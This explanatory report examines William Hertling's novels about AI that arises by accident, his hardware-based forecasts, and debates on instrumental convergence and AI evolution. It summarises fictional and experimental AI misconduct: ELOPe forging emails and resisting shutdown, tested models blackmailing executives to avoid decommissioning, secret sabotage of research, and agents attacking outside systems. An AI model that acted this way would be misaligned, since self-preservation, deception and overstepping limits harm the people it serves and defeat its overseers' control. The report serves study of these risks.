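# Unplanned AI in William Hertling's Singularity novels

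## Hertling's novels and his argument that AI would arrive unplanned

William Hertling (born 1970) is an American programmer and science fiction writer. He co-founded the security software company Tripwire, later worked as a web strategist and developer at Hewlett-Packard, and self-published the four novels of his Singularity series between 2011 and 2015. The singularity is the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. In the first two novels, an AI of general ability grows out of work aimed at something else. This report calls such AI "unplanned", while Hertling and his reviewers also call it accidental or emergent.

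Hertling meant the premise seriously, and he promoted the books as stories about realistic ways for "strong AI" to emerge. Strong AI is his usual term for what researchers now mostly call artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. Outside the fiction, he also used a spreadsheet to argue that such AI was coming whether or not any major institution decided to build it. The plots and the spreadsheet support different conclusions, though they are easy to confuse.

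### Four novels, two accidents

*Avogadro Corp*, which Hertling dates to December 2011, is set in about 2015 at the world's leading internet company. Programmers there are building ELOPe, the Email Language Optimization Project, which rewrites emails to make them more persuasive. ELOPe becomes the first AI of the series after its lead developer, afraid of losing the project's servers, gives it a hidden instruction to make the project succeed.

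*A.I. Apocalypse* followed in March 2012, and its story begins about ten years after the first novel's. Leon Tsarev is coerced into writing a computer virus, the Phage, which he bases on biological principles. It evolves out of control, and a society of many AIs develops from it.

*The Last Firewall* (August 2013) is set in 2035, when robots, AIs and neural implants are commonplace. A nineteen-year-old woman who can manipulate the net through her implant opposes Adam, an AI that has found a way around the restrictions on AIs and wants to dominate the world.

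*The Turing Exception*, the last novel, came out in March 2015, according to its BingeBooks page. It moves the story to 2043 (a shorter description on Hertling's website gives 2045), when runaway nanotechnology destroys Miami. An underground collective of AIs called XOR concludes that the earth has room for AIs or humans, but not both.

Only the first two books describe how AI begins, and they are the only ones in which it arises by accident. By 2035 AIs are an accepted part of society, with an institute to keep the peace between them and people, so anyone who creates another AI does so knowingly. The series as a whole therefore makes a weaker case for unplanned AI than its opening suggests.

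"Unplanned" can mean at least three things here. It can mean that nobody intended to create an AI, as when the makers wanted an email feature and produced an AI instead. It can mean that nobody intended the AI's goals. Or it can mean that many people worked separately, with no central project like the Manhattan Project. An AI can easily be unplanned in one sense but not in another. For example, a company might plan an AI for a decade and still end up with one whose goals it never chose, or ten thousand hobbyists might each deliberately try to build an AI with nobody in charge.

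ELOPe is unplanned in the sense that nobody at Avogadro intended to create an AI, or intended what its instruction came to mean in practice. But it came from a central project with one employer, one team and an enormous allocation of servers. The Phage is the clearer example of unplanned AI, since nobody intended it, nobody picked its goals, and no project exists once the virus is loose.

### The lunchtime dispute

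The first novel came out of an argument over lunch. Hertling maintained that faster processors would make human-level AI inevitable. His friend answered that people would have to do the programming, and that they were not smart enough to create something as smart as themselves. The friend challenged him to describe how such an AI could come about, and Hertling did so by extrapolating from known programming techniques. Danaylov (2014), in *William Hertling*, the notes to a podcast interview, adds that Hertling outlined the plot on the proverbial paper napkin.

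An accident is a clever answer to the friend's objection that nobody is smart enough to design a mind, because the mind can grow out of something people are smart enough to design. But a plot can show only that a sequence of events is coherent. The friend would have disputed the most important step, in which a persuasive email tool with a new instruction becomes an agent that makes its own plans, and a novelist can simply write that this happened. The story gives readers a way to picture AI, but for a reason to expect it they have to turn to Hertling's non-fiction.

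### The argument from hardware

Hertling makes the argument most fully in "How To Predict The Future", an essay he wrote in about 2012 as a guest post for the blog of Brad Feld, a technology investor. It starts with a failure of expert prediction. In the mid-1990s Hertling was a graduate student in computer science at the University of Arizona, where dozens of people were working on streaming video. Better compression and network protocols were always expected to make it practical soon, but year after year they did not. Hertling gave up on forecasting the software. He listed the computers he had owned, worked out how fast his modems had improved, and projected the trend forward. It reached a speed sufficient for streaming video in 2005, and YouTube arrived in February of that year.

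The first premise, then, is that hardware improves steadily. Two data points are enough for the calculation, and Hertling uses two personal computer processors. An Intel Pentium Pro of 1996 ran 541 million instructions per second (MIPS), and an Intel Core i7 of 2011 ran 177,730. That is a 328.5-fold gain in fifteen years, and the fifteenth root of 328.5 is 1.47. Processing power grew 1.47 times a year, or doubled about every 21 months. To forecast a later year one multiplies 177,730 by 1.47 once for every year after 2011, which gives about 5.8 million MIPS in 2020 and about 39.7 million in 2025. (Hertling calls this a linear trend. It is an exponential one, and the whole argument needs it to be.)

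For as long as Hertling could remember, people had been saying that computing power would soon stop growing. He recalls reading in the 1980s, in coverage of the Intel 80386, that chip-making was close to a fundamental limit. Manufacturers kept shrinking the parts anyway, and when clock speeds stopped climbing, they added more cores. He expected some new technology to take over whenever the current one reached its limit.

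His second premise is that an invention becomes possible once there is enough hardware for it, and not before. A motor vehicle, for example, requires a motor. This premise lets him use a smooth curve to predict a date for an invention, provided he knows how much hardware it needs. He could calculate this for video. A minimal picture of 320 by 200 pixels, at one byte per pixel and sixteen frames a second, requires about 8.2 million bits a second. Compression to a fifth of that size leaves about 1.6 million, so he only had to predict when home connections would be that fast.

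Hertling's argument depends most on the premise that an invention becomes inevitable once capable hardware is in wide use, because hundreds or thousands of people can then attempt it instead of a few experts. One of his examples is Napster. Once enough people had the bandwidth to share music, somebody was going to invent a service for sharing it, and Napster happened to be first. His other example is the autopilot for small unmanned aircraft. Skilled researchers once built these in laboratories for $20,000, and by 2012 part-time hobbyists were building them for $500.

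Hertling applied the argument to AI using Watson, the IBM system that had recently won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Watson ran on $3 million worth of hardware with 2,880 processing cores. Hertling expected personal computers to match that in about 2025, and hundreds of thousands of enthusiasts, rather than one team at IBM, to then work on an open-source equivalent. "Then AI will really take off," he wrote. The essay doesn't show how he reached the 2025 date, but a rough calculation gives a similar one. The 2011 chip in his table had six cores, so Watson had as many cores as 480 such chips. At 1.47 times a year, a 480-fold gain takes sixteen years, until 2027.

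For human-level AI, Hertling gave a much wider window, from 2024 to 2050, because estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously and the date also depends on how many computers one may use at once. The early end of the window assumes a cluster of a thousand or more. At Hertling's growth rate of 1.47 times a year, a single machine takes about eighteen years to become a thousand times faster. So if the work divides neatly among the machines, someone with a thousand computers reaches any given level about eighteen years before someone with one. This puts hobbyists at a disadvantage, though Hertling did not draw that conclusion.

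### How good is the method?

The method has some successes. The same spreadsheet projected a music downloading service for 1999 or 2000, and Napster launched in June 1999. From the modems Hertling owned in 1986 and 1998, it projected a 25-megabit connection for 2012, when he had 30. But another forecast in the essay failed. Hertling predicted that the last hard drive with magnetic platters would leave the factory in 2016, because flash memory would have overtaken magnetic disks by then. Manufacturers are still making them ten years later, largely because disks stayed cheaper per byte. He could use the trend to estimate when a replacement would be feasible, but not whether people would find it worthwhile.

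Hertling's method is harder to apply to AI than to streaming video. He knew what streaming video was and could calculate its requirements with simple arithmetic, but nobody could do that for human-level intelligence in 2012. He used the brain as the yardstick and dismissed the idea that programmers might find a more efficient design, preferring to "bet on millions of years of evolution". That bet is reasonable, but it is an assumption about software, and the main appeal of his argument was that it let one ignore software.

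Hertling attached caveats to his method. Some trends hit hard limits, as the settlement of new land did in the 1800s. Others undermine themselves. A forecaster in the 1890s, for example, might have projected that horse manure would bury New York. And some inventions cannot be predicted this way at all. Hertling doubted that anyone could have predicted Wikipedia from hardware, even with hindsight.

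That last concession matters because of how Hertling used Wikipedia elsewhere. In March 2012 he discussed the future of AI on a panel at South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival in Austin, Texas. *Podcast from The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Hertling, 2012) lists the other panelists as the novelist Daniel H. Wilson, the mathematician Chris Robson and the technology writer Gene Kim. One of them, whom Hertling describes only as a roboticist, objected that the problems of AI are hard and that only highly intelligent people working on obscure mathematics can solve them. On this view, AI would continue to progress through small, hard-won advances in narrow fields.

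Hertling's reply appeared a month later in IEEE Spectrum's *The Future of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Is Open* (2012). He supposed that a decade earlier the people at Encyclopaedia Britannica had been sure their business would not change. Then Wikipedia showed that a crowd could produce something broader, deeper and more accurate than a small pool of experts. He made the point more gently in his essay for Feld, where he did not dispute that AI needed talented researchers but wrote that the world has plenty of talented people, more than 100,000 of whom had just signed up for Stanford's free online course on AI.

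Hertling granted the roboticist's point that computing power alone is not enough, but added a supply of people to do the remaining work. This concedes more than it seems to, because his argument then depends on whether the work can be divided among them. Strangers can write an encyclopaedia's millions of articles separately, and errors in one do little damage to the others. It is much less obvious that the hard problems of AI can be divided this way, and the example of Wikipedia cannot settle the question.

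Even if the reply works, it shows only that AI needs no central project. It doesn't show that AI can arise without anyone intending it, since all of those hundreds of thousands of enthusiasts would be trying to build one. Hertling's non-fiction argument for AI without a master plan therefore does very little to support the premise of his first two novels, in which AI arises without anyone meaning to make it.

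Hertling wrote more about goals and harms that nobody intends in a blog post in late 2014, when Elon Musk's warnings had made AI risk a popular topic. He thought it unlikely that an AI would improve itself to vast intelligence within hours or months, and he called a war of killer robots hardly worth discussing next to more likely dangers. He worried more about harm without malice: a failed electrical grid, homes without heat in winter, or driverless delivery trucks that stop while a city has three days' food. In an earlier post, he had suggested that the first problems would come from too little intelligence, and pointed to stock-trading programs that could wreck an economy without understanding what they had done. None of these harms requires AI itself to arise by accident, and Hertling seems to have expected people to build such systems on purpose and put them in charge of things.

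### What happened instead

The most capable AI systems came from organisations that had said they would build them, whereas the AI in *Avogadro Corp* emerges unexpectedly from work on an email feature. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, a year before the novel appeared, took "solve intelligence" as its mission. OpenAI, in its 2018 charter, defined its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and committed to trying to build safe AGI directly. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, uses the term AGI less but has worked on large general-purpose models from the start. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which owns DeepMind.

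Companies with money did not wait for the personal computer either. In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer that it had built for OpenAI alone. It had more than 285,000 processor cores, compared with Watson's 2,880, and 10,000 graphics processors, the chips on which most AI training runs. If ten thousand chips do ten thousand times the work of one, then at Hertling's rate of growth an enthusiast with a single chip would need about 24 years to catch up. Companies got that computing power sooner by buying more chips, and they have since moved to far larger clusters.

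The novel is the better forecast here. In Hertling's synopsis, ELOPe is so inefficient that it needs thousands of times more servers than any other project at the company, and the whole plot depends on who gets them. An AI that begins in the data centres of a giant internet company and uses computing power at a rate that alarms the executives is much closer to what happened than an AI that begins among hobbyists. The novel was wrong, however, to suppose that the executives would not know what they were paying for.

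The essay was partly right, however. At another panel of the time, most of the audience and the other speakers put strong AI fifty years away, which Hertling thought dangerous because people do not prepare for anything so distant. Progress since then has been much closer to his window than to theirs. His date for the Watson-class personal computer also holds up reasonably well, at least in terms of capability, since by 2025 a good home computer could run a freely downloadable language model that answers general-knowledge questions and writes code. The enthusiasts he expected also appeared in great numbers. Danaylov (2015), in *William Hertling*, lists the spread of the hardware needed to run AGI among the topics of a second interview. Running or adapting a finished model takes far less hardware than training a leading one, which requires a huge cluster.

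That difference explains why the best open models could follow the leading ones by months rather than decades. Enthusiasts could download the models instead of rebuilding them on their own machines. But most of those open models came from companies, many of them Chinese, that had large clusters and had set out to make them. The lack of a single master plan gives Hertling's argument some support, but the models came mainly from several company projects rather than a crowd of enthusiasts.

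### Unplanned abilities in planned systems

Developers built these systems deliberately, but they did not plan everything the systems can do. A developer trains a large model on varied material to be generally capable, then discovers many of its abilities through testing. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its ability to attack software. Anthropic said it had not specifically trained the model for this, and that the skill came with general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working without supervision.

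The word "unplanned" needs qualifying here, because the account is the developer's own and outsiders cannot inspect the training to confirm it. The skill is also close to one Anthropic was certainly training for, since a programmer who can find and repair a flaw already has much of the skill needed to exploit it. Hertling made nearly the same point when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered two million dollars for a fully automated cyber defence system. He wrote that defence requires an understanding of offence, and predicted that the contest would radically increase cyber offence as a side effect.

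The case doesn't exactly fit any of the three senses of "unplanned". Anthropic intended to build an AI and ran a central project to do it, and the skill at hacking, which nobody had chosen, is not a goal. ELOPe's makers are in a similar position when their email tool proves more persuasive than they expected, except that they have also given it a goal to pursue through persuasion.

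## How ELOPe's goal goes wrong, and what AI-risk researchers argue

David Ryan, who leads the ELOPe project at Avogadro, gives the software its goal in a single night, after he has run out of other ideas. At that point ELOPe is a statistical writing aid that suggests changes to a user's draft email to make it more likely to get the result the user wants. According to a review of the novel in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2014), it uses the kind of text analysis that won *Jeopardy!* for Watson. Because Avogadro runs the email service, ELOPe can also analyze how each recipient has responded to other people. It might find that one manager is persuaded by cost figures and another by praise. In the pilot test, the suggestions work even on members of the ELOPe team, who know that software has improved what they are reading.

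David impresses the executives with these results but doesn't tell them how many servers the software needs. When they find out, he has two weeks to reduce the number, and he can't. He needs to persuade someone instead, and ELOPe is a very good tool for that. Hertling describes what David does next in *The lost Kickstarter campaign* (2014), a synopsis he wrote for a crowdfunding campaign, never used, and later published. David adds "a directive in the software to maximize the project success". ELOPe then reads the company's email and secretly rewrites any message that mentions ELOPe so that it favours the project.

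With this change, ELOPe has one standing aim of its own instead of taking the aim of each message from the user. Users also used to see the suggested wording and decide whether to send it, and now nobody does.

At first David gets what he wanted. Other divisions lose 5,000 servers to ELOPe, and experts in high-performance computing arrive to help. Harmless-looking emails persuade people to build new features that make ELOPe more powerful. Then people who look closely at the project are locked out of their accounts. Mike Williams, the chief architect, leaves for Wisconsin on a false errand just when David needs him. ELOPe sends messages in other people's names, moves money and staff, and orders upgrades and weapons for the company's offshore data centres. Hertling's page for *Avogadro Corp* describes ELOPe as "arming itself in pursuit of its own agenda". Gene Keyes, an auditor who distrusts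 computers, notices the financial discrepancies. He keeps his records on paper, where ELOPe cannot change them.

In Hertling's synopsis, David gives ELOPe an instruction about the project's success, not a survival instinct. ELOPe protects itself because a cancelled project cannot succeed.

### A worked example

The novel gives no figures for how ELOPe chooses between emails, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ELOPe needs an executive to approve more servers and has three candidate emails. It scores each email only by how likely it is to win approval.

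| Candidate email | Chance of approval | Score after a penalty for dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: the software is slow and needs more servers | 10% | 10 |
| Exaggerated: the team has nearly fixed the problem | 35% | 35 − 15 = 20 |
| Forged: the chief executive orders the transfer | 70% | 70 − 40 = 30 |

The forged email has a much higher chance of approval. ELOPe doesn't need malice or a liking for forgery to choose it, because its score gives no credit for honesty.

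The last column shows why penalising dishonesty is harder than it looks. If the penalty for forgery is only 40 points, ELOPe still sends the forged email. The penalty has to exceed 60 before the honest email scores higher. The designer would also have to think of locked accounts and false errands and set a large enough penalty for each, because ELOPe loses no points for anything the designer forgets.

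Suppose the project has a 50% chance of being cancelled and, if it survives, an 80% chance of success. Its overall chance of success is half of 80%, or 40%. Better code might raise the 80% to 90%, and the overall chance to 45%. ELOPe could instead send an email that gets the project's main critic out of town during the week of the decision. If that cuts the chance of cancellation to 10%, the overall chance of success becomes 90% of 80%, or 72%. The email raises the chance of success by 32 percentage points, compared with five for better code, even though it doesn't improve the software.

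In general, if a cancelled project has no chance of success, a project's overall chance of success is (1 − *c*) × *s*, where *c* is the chance of cancellation and *s* is the chance of success if the project survives. Reducing *c* by an amount *d* raises the overall chance by *d* × *s*, which is a gain whenever *s* is above zero, whatever "success" means.

### The general argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already put forward the idea behind this calculation in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives". He argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it. One of his examples was a robot built only to play chess, which would resist being switched off because it could not win games while off.

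A few months after *Avogadro Corp* appeared, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form, the instrumental convergence thesis (Bostrom 2012). The thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate, or instrumental, goals, because these help achieve nearly any final goal. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the thesis part of a larger argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

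The argument applies only to a strong optimiser, a system that is good at finding whatever scores best, including things its makers never considered. The system's goal must also be misspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the makers care about, so pursuing it well does harm. These two conditions are enough to produce the forged email. Instrumental goals then explain why the harm grows. People could correct a system that merely scored badly, but correcting or shutting down this one would lower its score, so it has a reason to stop them.

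ELOPe is a clear example of a misspecified goal. David wants the project to succeed, and he also wants his colleagues to keep their jobs and accounts, but he writes down only the first. He is also responsible for more than this omission. He had already misled the executives about the servers, and he instructed ELOPe to tamper secretly with other people's mail, so its first deception was one he ordered.

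ELOPe is a weaker illustration of instrumental goals than Omohundro's chess robot, because chess has nothing to do with staying switched on. David's goal of making the project succeed is closely tied to the project continuing, and one could say that he asked for ELOPe's survival in slightly different words. A clearer example would be an ELOPe that had only its original aim of helping users write persuasive emails and began to defend its servers anyway.

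The largest gap in the story is between scoring emails and making plans. The philosopher David Thorstad draws a distinction that helps here. Bostrom's statement of the thesis, as Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, points out, infers one claim from another. The first claim is that certain things, such as resources, would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal. The second is that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. My calculator would do more sums with a fresh battery, and it has never tried to get one. (Nor has it ever sent me to Wisconsin.)

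ELOPe has the same gap to cross. It can learn from past email which wording persuades a given manager. To send Mike to Wisconsin in order to influence a decision elsewhere, it must also predict how his absence will change what other people do, and prefer that outcome to an immediate one. Buying weapons requires still more, including some idea of an armed attack. A scoring rule can rank plans, but it doesn't explain how an email tool comes up with them. Later language models make the gap look narrower than it did in 2011, because developers first train them to predict text, and much of what people write consists of plans, orders and negotiations. ELOPe gains these abilities in the novel, but Hertling doesn't show how.

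### Would most goals lead to self-protection?

Some philosophers doubt the thesis even for agents that can plan. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its current desires. But he finds no good reason to expect it to favour its own survival or to gather resources. Survival may frustrate as many possible desires as it serves.

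Defenders can answer that a single choice between random outcomes is the wrong test. Resources and survival matter because they put an agent in a better position to act later, so we can't learn much about them from a model unless it includes later choices and actions that resemble acquiring resources. Defenders can also reply that developers build systems to finish tasks rather than picking goals at random, and a system usually has to keep running to finish its task. I find the second reply stronger for ELOPe, because its goal is known and plainly depends on the project continuing.

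Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute a different item on Bostrom's list in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to pursue any of its goals. This argument does not apply to ELOPe's behaviour, since David and Mike try to shut it down rather than give it a new goal.

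Even if AI systems do tend to seek power, the tendency might be mild. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor, and they regard the thesis's exact strength as still under investigation. In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) accepts that the argument has some logical foundation, but objects that Bostrom treats a possible disaster as a likely one. He also holds that the danger is specific to systems that maximise a reward.

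ELOPe is the kind of system Goertzel means, because it optimizes a single score and nothing else. Evidence that differently built systems would behave the same way would have to come from real systems, not from the novel.

### The email tool that Google built

In November 2015, close to when Hertling's novel is set, Google released a real email assistant called Smart Reply, which read an incoming email and offered a few short answers. One neural network turned the message into a list of numbers that captured its gist, and a second used those numbers to write a reply one word at a time.

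An early prototype of Google's email-reply system suggested "I love you" in response to almost anything. *Computer, respond to this email* (Google, 2015) explains that the system was producing likely replies, as its developers had trained it to do. People write "I love you" very often, so the system suggested it when no other reply was clearly more likely.

The developers fixed this by adjusting for how common each reply was overall. In an invented example, "I love you" has a 3% chance of being the reply to a question about a meeting and "Tuesday works" has a 2% chance, so "I love you" ranks first on likelihood alone. But "I love you" makes up 4% of all replies and "Tuesday works" only 0.1%. Dividing each reply's chance by its share of all replies gives 0.75 for "I love you" and 20 for "Tuesday works", which now ranks first.

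Smart Reply was a real email tool with a misspecified goal, but it did no harm. The developers saw the silly suggestions, and users had to tap a reply before it was sent. Smart Reply also had no lasting goal that a correction would threaten. Hertling wrote on his blog that it was "not exactly ELOPe, but definitely getting closer all the time". It resembled ELOPe during the pilot test, before David removed the user's choice.

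### Language models that faced replacement

Ten years later, researchers at Anthropic and several other institutions put language models in a situation much closer to ELOPe's. They tested 16 leading models in simulated companies where each model could read company email and act without supervision, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic study* describes. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from the email that the company was about to shut it down and that the executive responsible was having an affair.

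Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the highest rate of blackmail was 96%. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical piece of reasoning, in which the model notes that its primary goal is to serve American interests and that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so", and concludes that it must prevent its decommissioning. This is the same reasoning as in the worked example, but without the numbers, and the model's starting goal does not mention survival.

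The experiment has serious limits as evidence about ordinary use. The companies and people were fictional, and *Good Models, Bad Choices* emphasises that the researchers built the scenarios to press a model into choosing between failure and misconduct. The 96% rate comes from one contrived situation, so it does not mean that a model with access to office email will usually blackmail someone.

An earlier test also casts doubt on whether instrumental reasoning fully explains the behaviour. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a test in which Claude Opus 4 faced replacement by another AI. Blackmail was more common when the replacement had different values, as the theory predicts. But Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs when the emails described a more capable replacement with the same values. A model that only maximised its goals should have accepted that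 replacement, because the new model would serve those goals better.

Kutasov and Jermyn's team offer another explanation. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. It probably learned those expectations from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Further training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misconduct, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. Nobody has traced any of this to Hertling's books, but a model that acts like ELOPe may be partly imitating similar fictional AIs, in which case the resemblance would be weaker evidence of novelists' foresight.

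The same team found that correct behaviour was surprisingly hard to teach by example. When they trained a model on thousands of cases in which an AI declined a similar temptation, its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* adds that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely on this test. The slightly older Sonnet 4.5 had come close to zero after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models did. A very good score on a known test is therefore limited evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

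Newer models fail in other ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in models from six developers, again in simulations. In one scenario, a model working as a research assistant objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while most of the other models never did. The researchers warn against ranking models by these rates because they had adjusted the scenario to draw out failures from particular models, including Gemini.

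They also distinguish harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request, from misalignment, in which it acts on its own motives against instructions. In another of their scenarios, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment from investors. ELOPe starts with harmful compliance, carrying out David's deception, and moves to misalignment when it deceives him.

Two investigations in 2026 examined real systems rather than simulated companies. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack over several days on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that Claude models had broken into outside companies'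 systems by recklessly pursuing the exercises they were working on, and found no sign that the models had any other goal.

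## The Phage: AI from evolution, without a chosen goal

ELOPe and the language models in these tests all started from a task that somebody had set. The AIs in Hertling's second novel, *A.I. Apocalypse*, instead descend from a computer virus and pursue whatever helped earlier copies of it to spread.

### From a virus to a society

Leon Tsarev is a high-school student who hopes to study biology. His uncle Alexis works for the mob in Russia, writing software that hijacks other people's computers to form a botnet, a network that criminals control remotely. The botnet has been shrinking, which a review by Wayland (2012) attributes to ELOPe, and Alexis's employers threaten to kill him. Leon doesn't want to help until a large man with a Russian accent stops him on the way home from school.

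Leon knows little about computer viruses, so he borrows from biology. Fourmilab describes the Phage as able to evolve, and to identify algorithms on the machines it infects and build them into itself. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up genes from one another, a process called lateral or horizontal gene transfer. Alexis uploads the Phage to the 5,000 computers left in his botnet.

By the time he wakes up, the Phage has taken over most of the world's networked devices. Phones, vehicles and electronic door locks no longer work. The virus has not taken over ELOPe's private network or military networks behind strict firewalls. It keeps changing, and copies that work together achieve more than copies that work alone. Clusters of infected computers begin to act as single units, much as cells once formed bodies. Each cluster then becomes intelligent, as a separate AI.

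These AIs form tribes that trade and track one another's reputations. Feld credits them with "a society, and a will to live". Hertling told the writer Giulio Prisco that he wanted to start from the AI and see what culture would emerge.

### How selection can produce a goal

Evolution needs variation, inheritance and selection, which means that copies must differ from one another, each copy must resemble the one it came from, and the differences must affect how many copies each one leaves.

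Suppose there are 1,000 copies of a virus, and a copying error in one of them disables some virus scanners (the numbers here are invented). Every hour each copy makes one more copy, and then the scanners delete half of the ordinary copies but only 40% of the altered ones. The number of ordinary copies stays at 999, while the number of altered copies grows by 20% an hour. After 38 hours the altered copies outnumber the ordinary ones, and after three days they make up 99.8% of the population.

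Anyone who found the virus on the third day would see that it resisted deletion and might reasonably say that it wanted to live, even though no copy in this example tries to survive or knows what a scanner is.

If a variety makes up a share *p* of the population and grows by a factor *g* in the next round, its share after that round is *p* × *g* / *G*, where *G* is the average growth factor of the whole population. The share rises whenever *g* is greater than *G*, whether or not anyone intended it.

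A person wrote ELOPe's instruction, whereas the Phage's aims are whatever helped its ancestors persist. Leon gives it the means to copy itself and change, but no purpose that its descendants must keep. The mob has a purpose for it, but selection works against that purpose because a copy that does the mob's work has less time to spread. By morning the infected machines run only the Phage, which makes them useless as a botnet.

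### What evolving programs have done

Programs can evolve like this. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs competed for processor time and memory. He wrote one self-copying program by hand and let its descendants mutate. As *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts, they diversified until some lived as parasites on others and some in symbiosis, though Ray had designed neither. Leon also writes the first self-copier by hand, but Ray kept his programs inside the simulation.

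In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started without a hand-written ancestor. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were commands, so most of the code did nothing. In each round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and split it again. A program could overwrite its own code and its partner's, so a run generally changed both. The researchers set no target and gave no rewards.

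Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. To test whether they had been there from the start, the team also ran 1,000 fresh soups for only 128 epochs, and self-copiers took over in three of them. When the team planted one working self-copier in each soup, it took over in 22% of these short runs. A self-copier usually fails to establish itself because its neighbours may overwrite it first.

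The team concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. Two years later, some of the same Google researchers revised this conclusion in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), using a test that could detect a single self-copier before it took over. The soup produced its first self-copier after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing completely random programs took 29 million, but drawing random programs in which half the bytes were commands took only 450,000. Interaction between programs was therefore not an especially good way of finding a self-copier, although a self-copier still needed it to spread.

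That result doesn't make the Phage less plausible, because Leon designed it to copy itself. But the same paper casts some doubt on how quickly Leon solves the problem of gene exchange in software, which he does before going to bed. Knierim and colleagues believe that biology gains a great deal from exchanging genes, but they don't think their soup models this effectively, and they call a good computational version an open problem.

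### From copying to thinking

All these programs are very far from intelligence. A typical self-copier in the soup moves a few dozen bytes from one place to another and has no language, plans or model of its surroundings. Getting from there to a trading society within days, as happens in the novel, requires several assumptions.

One assumption is that enough hardware will produce a mind. Wayland sees it in both novels, as the idea that if you connect enough computers, "something will click". The soup experiments give it little support. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. They could write a self-copying program in it by hand, but none arose by itself, even after billions of executions. In Hertling's essay for Feld, hundreds of thousands of people turned capable hardware into inventions, whereas the Phage has only selection.

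The Phage's speed helps less than one might expect. At one generation per second, it would go through 259,200 generations in three days. The same number of human generations, at 25 years each, would take about 6.5 million years, roughly the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But our ancestors were already apes at the start of that period and had most of the traits that human intelligence depends on.

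The novel also assumes that selection keeps rewarding intelligence, but a small, simple program may spread just as well. On a simulated Intel 8080 processor, the successful self-copiers always seemed to consist of the same two bytes repeated. Evolution doesn't always stop at the simplest solution, though. On another simulated chip, the Z80, more capable copiers replaced simpler ones several times, but they were better only at copying.

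Leon's best idea is to let the virus borrow existing code. The world's computers already hold software for recognising speech or planning a route, so the Phage need not reinvent it. But it does have to work out which code is useful and how to connect it, which takes a good deal of understanding. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry and two co-authors have since suggested, as Stuff reports, that a large language model could predict what functions it needs to survive, then find code for them and incorporate it. This makes the borrowing more plausible than it was in 2012. However, a language model would already be intelligent, whereas the Phage is supposed to become intelligent by borrowing.

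### Would competition select for selfish AI?

Selection might matter more for AI that people have already made capable. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

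To support the first premise, he argues that AIs meet the three conditions for evolution. Developers build many different systems, they base new ones on old ones, and some systems spread further than others. Competition between companies and between militaries makes the selection intense.

In his case for selfishness, he compares two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in daily operations that removing it would be painful. The first is much more likely to be removed. He also imagines that some companies tell their AIs not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. The AIs with the looser rule have more options, so they tend to do better and more companies copy them. Unlike ELOPe, these AIs don't have to reason about their own survival.

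In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object that selfishness doesn't follow from the three conditions. Sheep meet them too, and centuries of breeding have not made sheep domineering. They say the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Developers decide which AIs to copy, and their customers and regulators want obedient ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic.

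Hendrycks had anticipated this kind of objection in his paper. He argued that developers do not choose freely, because a company that prefers a safer system to a more competitive one may lose to a rival that doesn't. Their choices therefore mostly reflect market pressure. He also pointed out that an AI can spread by only appearing useful. Sycophancy is a good example, so it is odd that the other side finds it reassuring.

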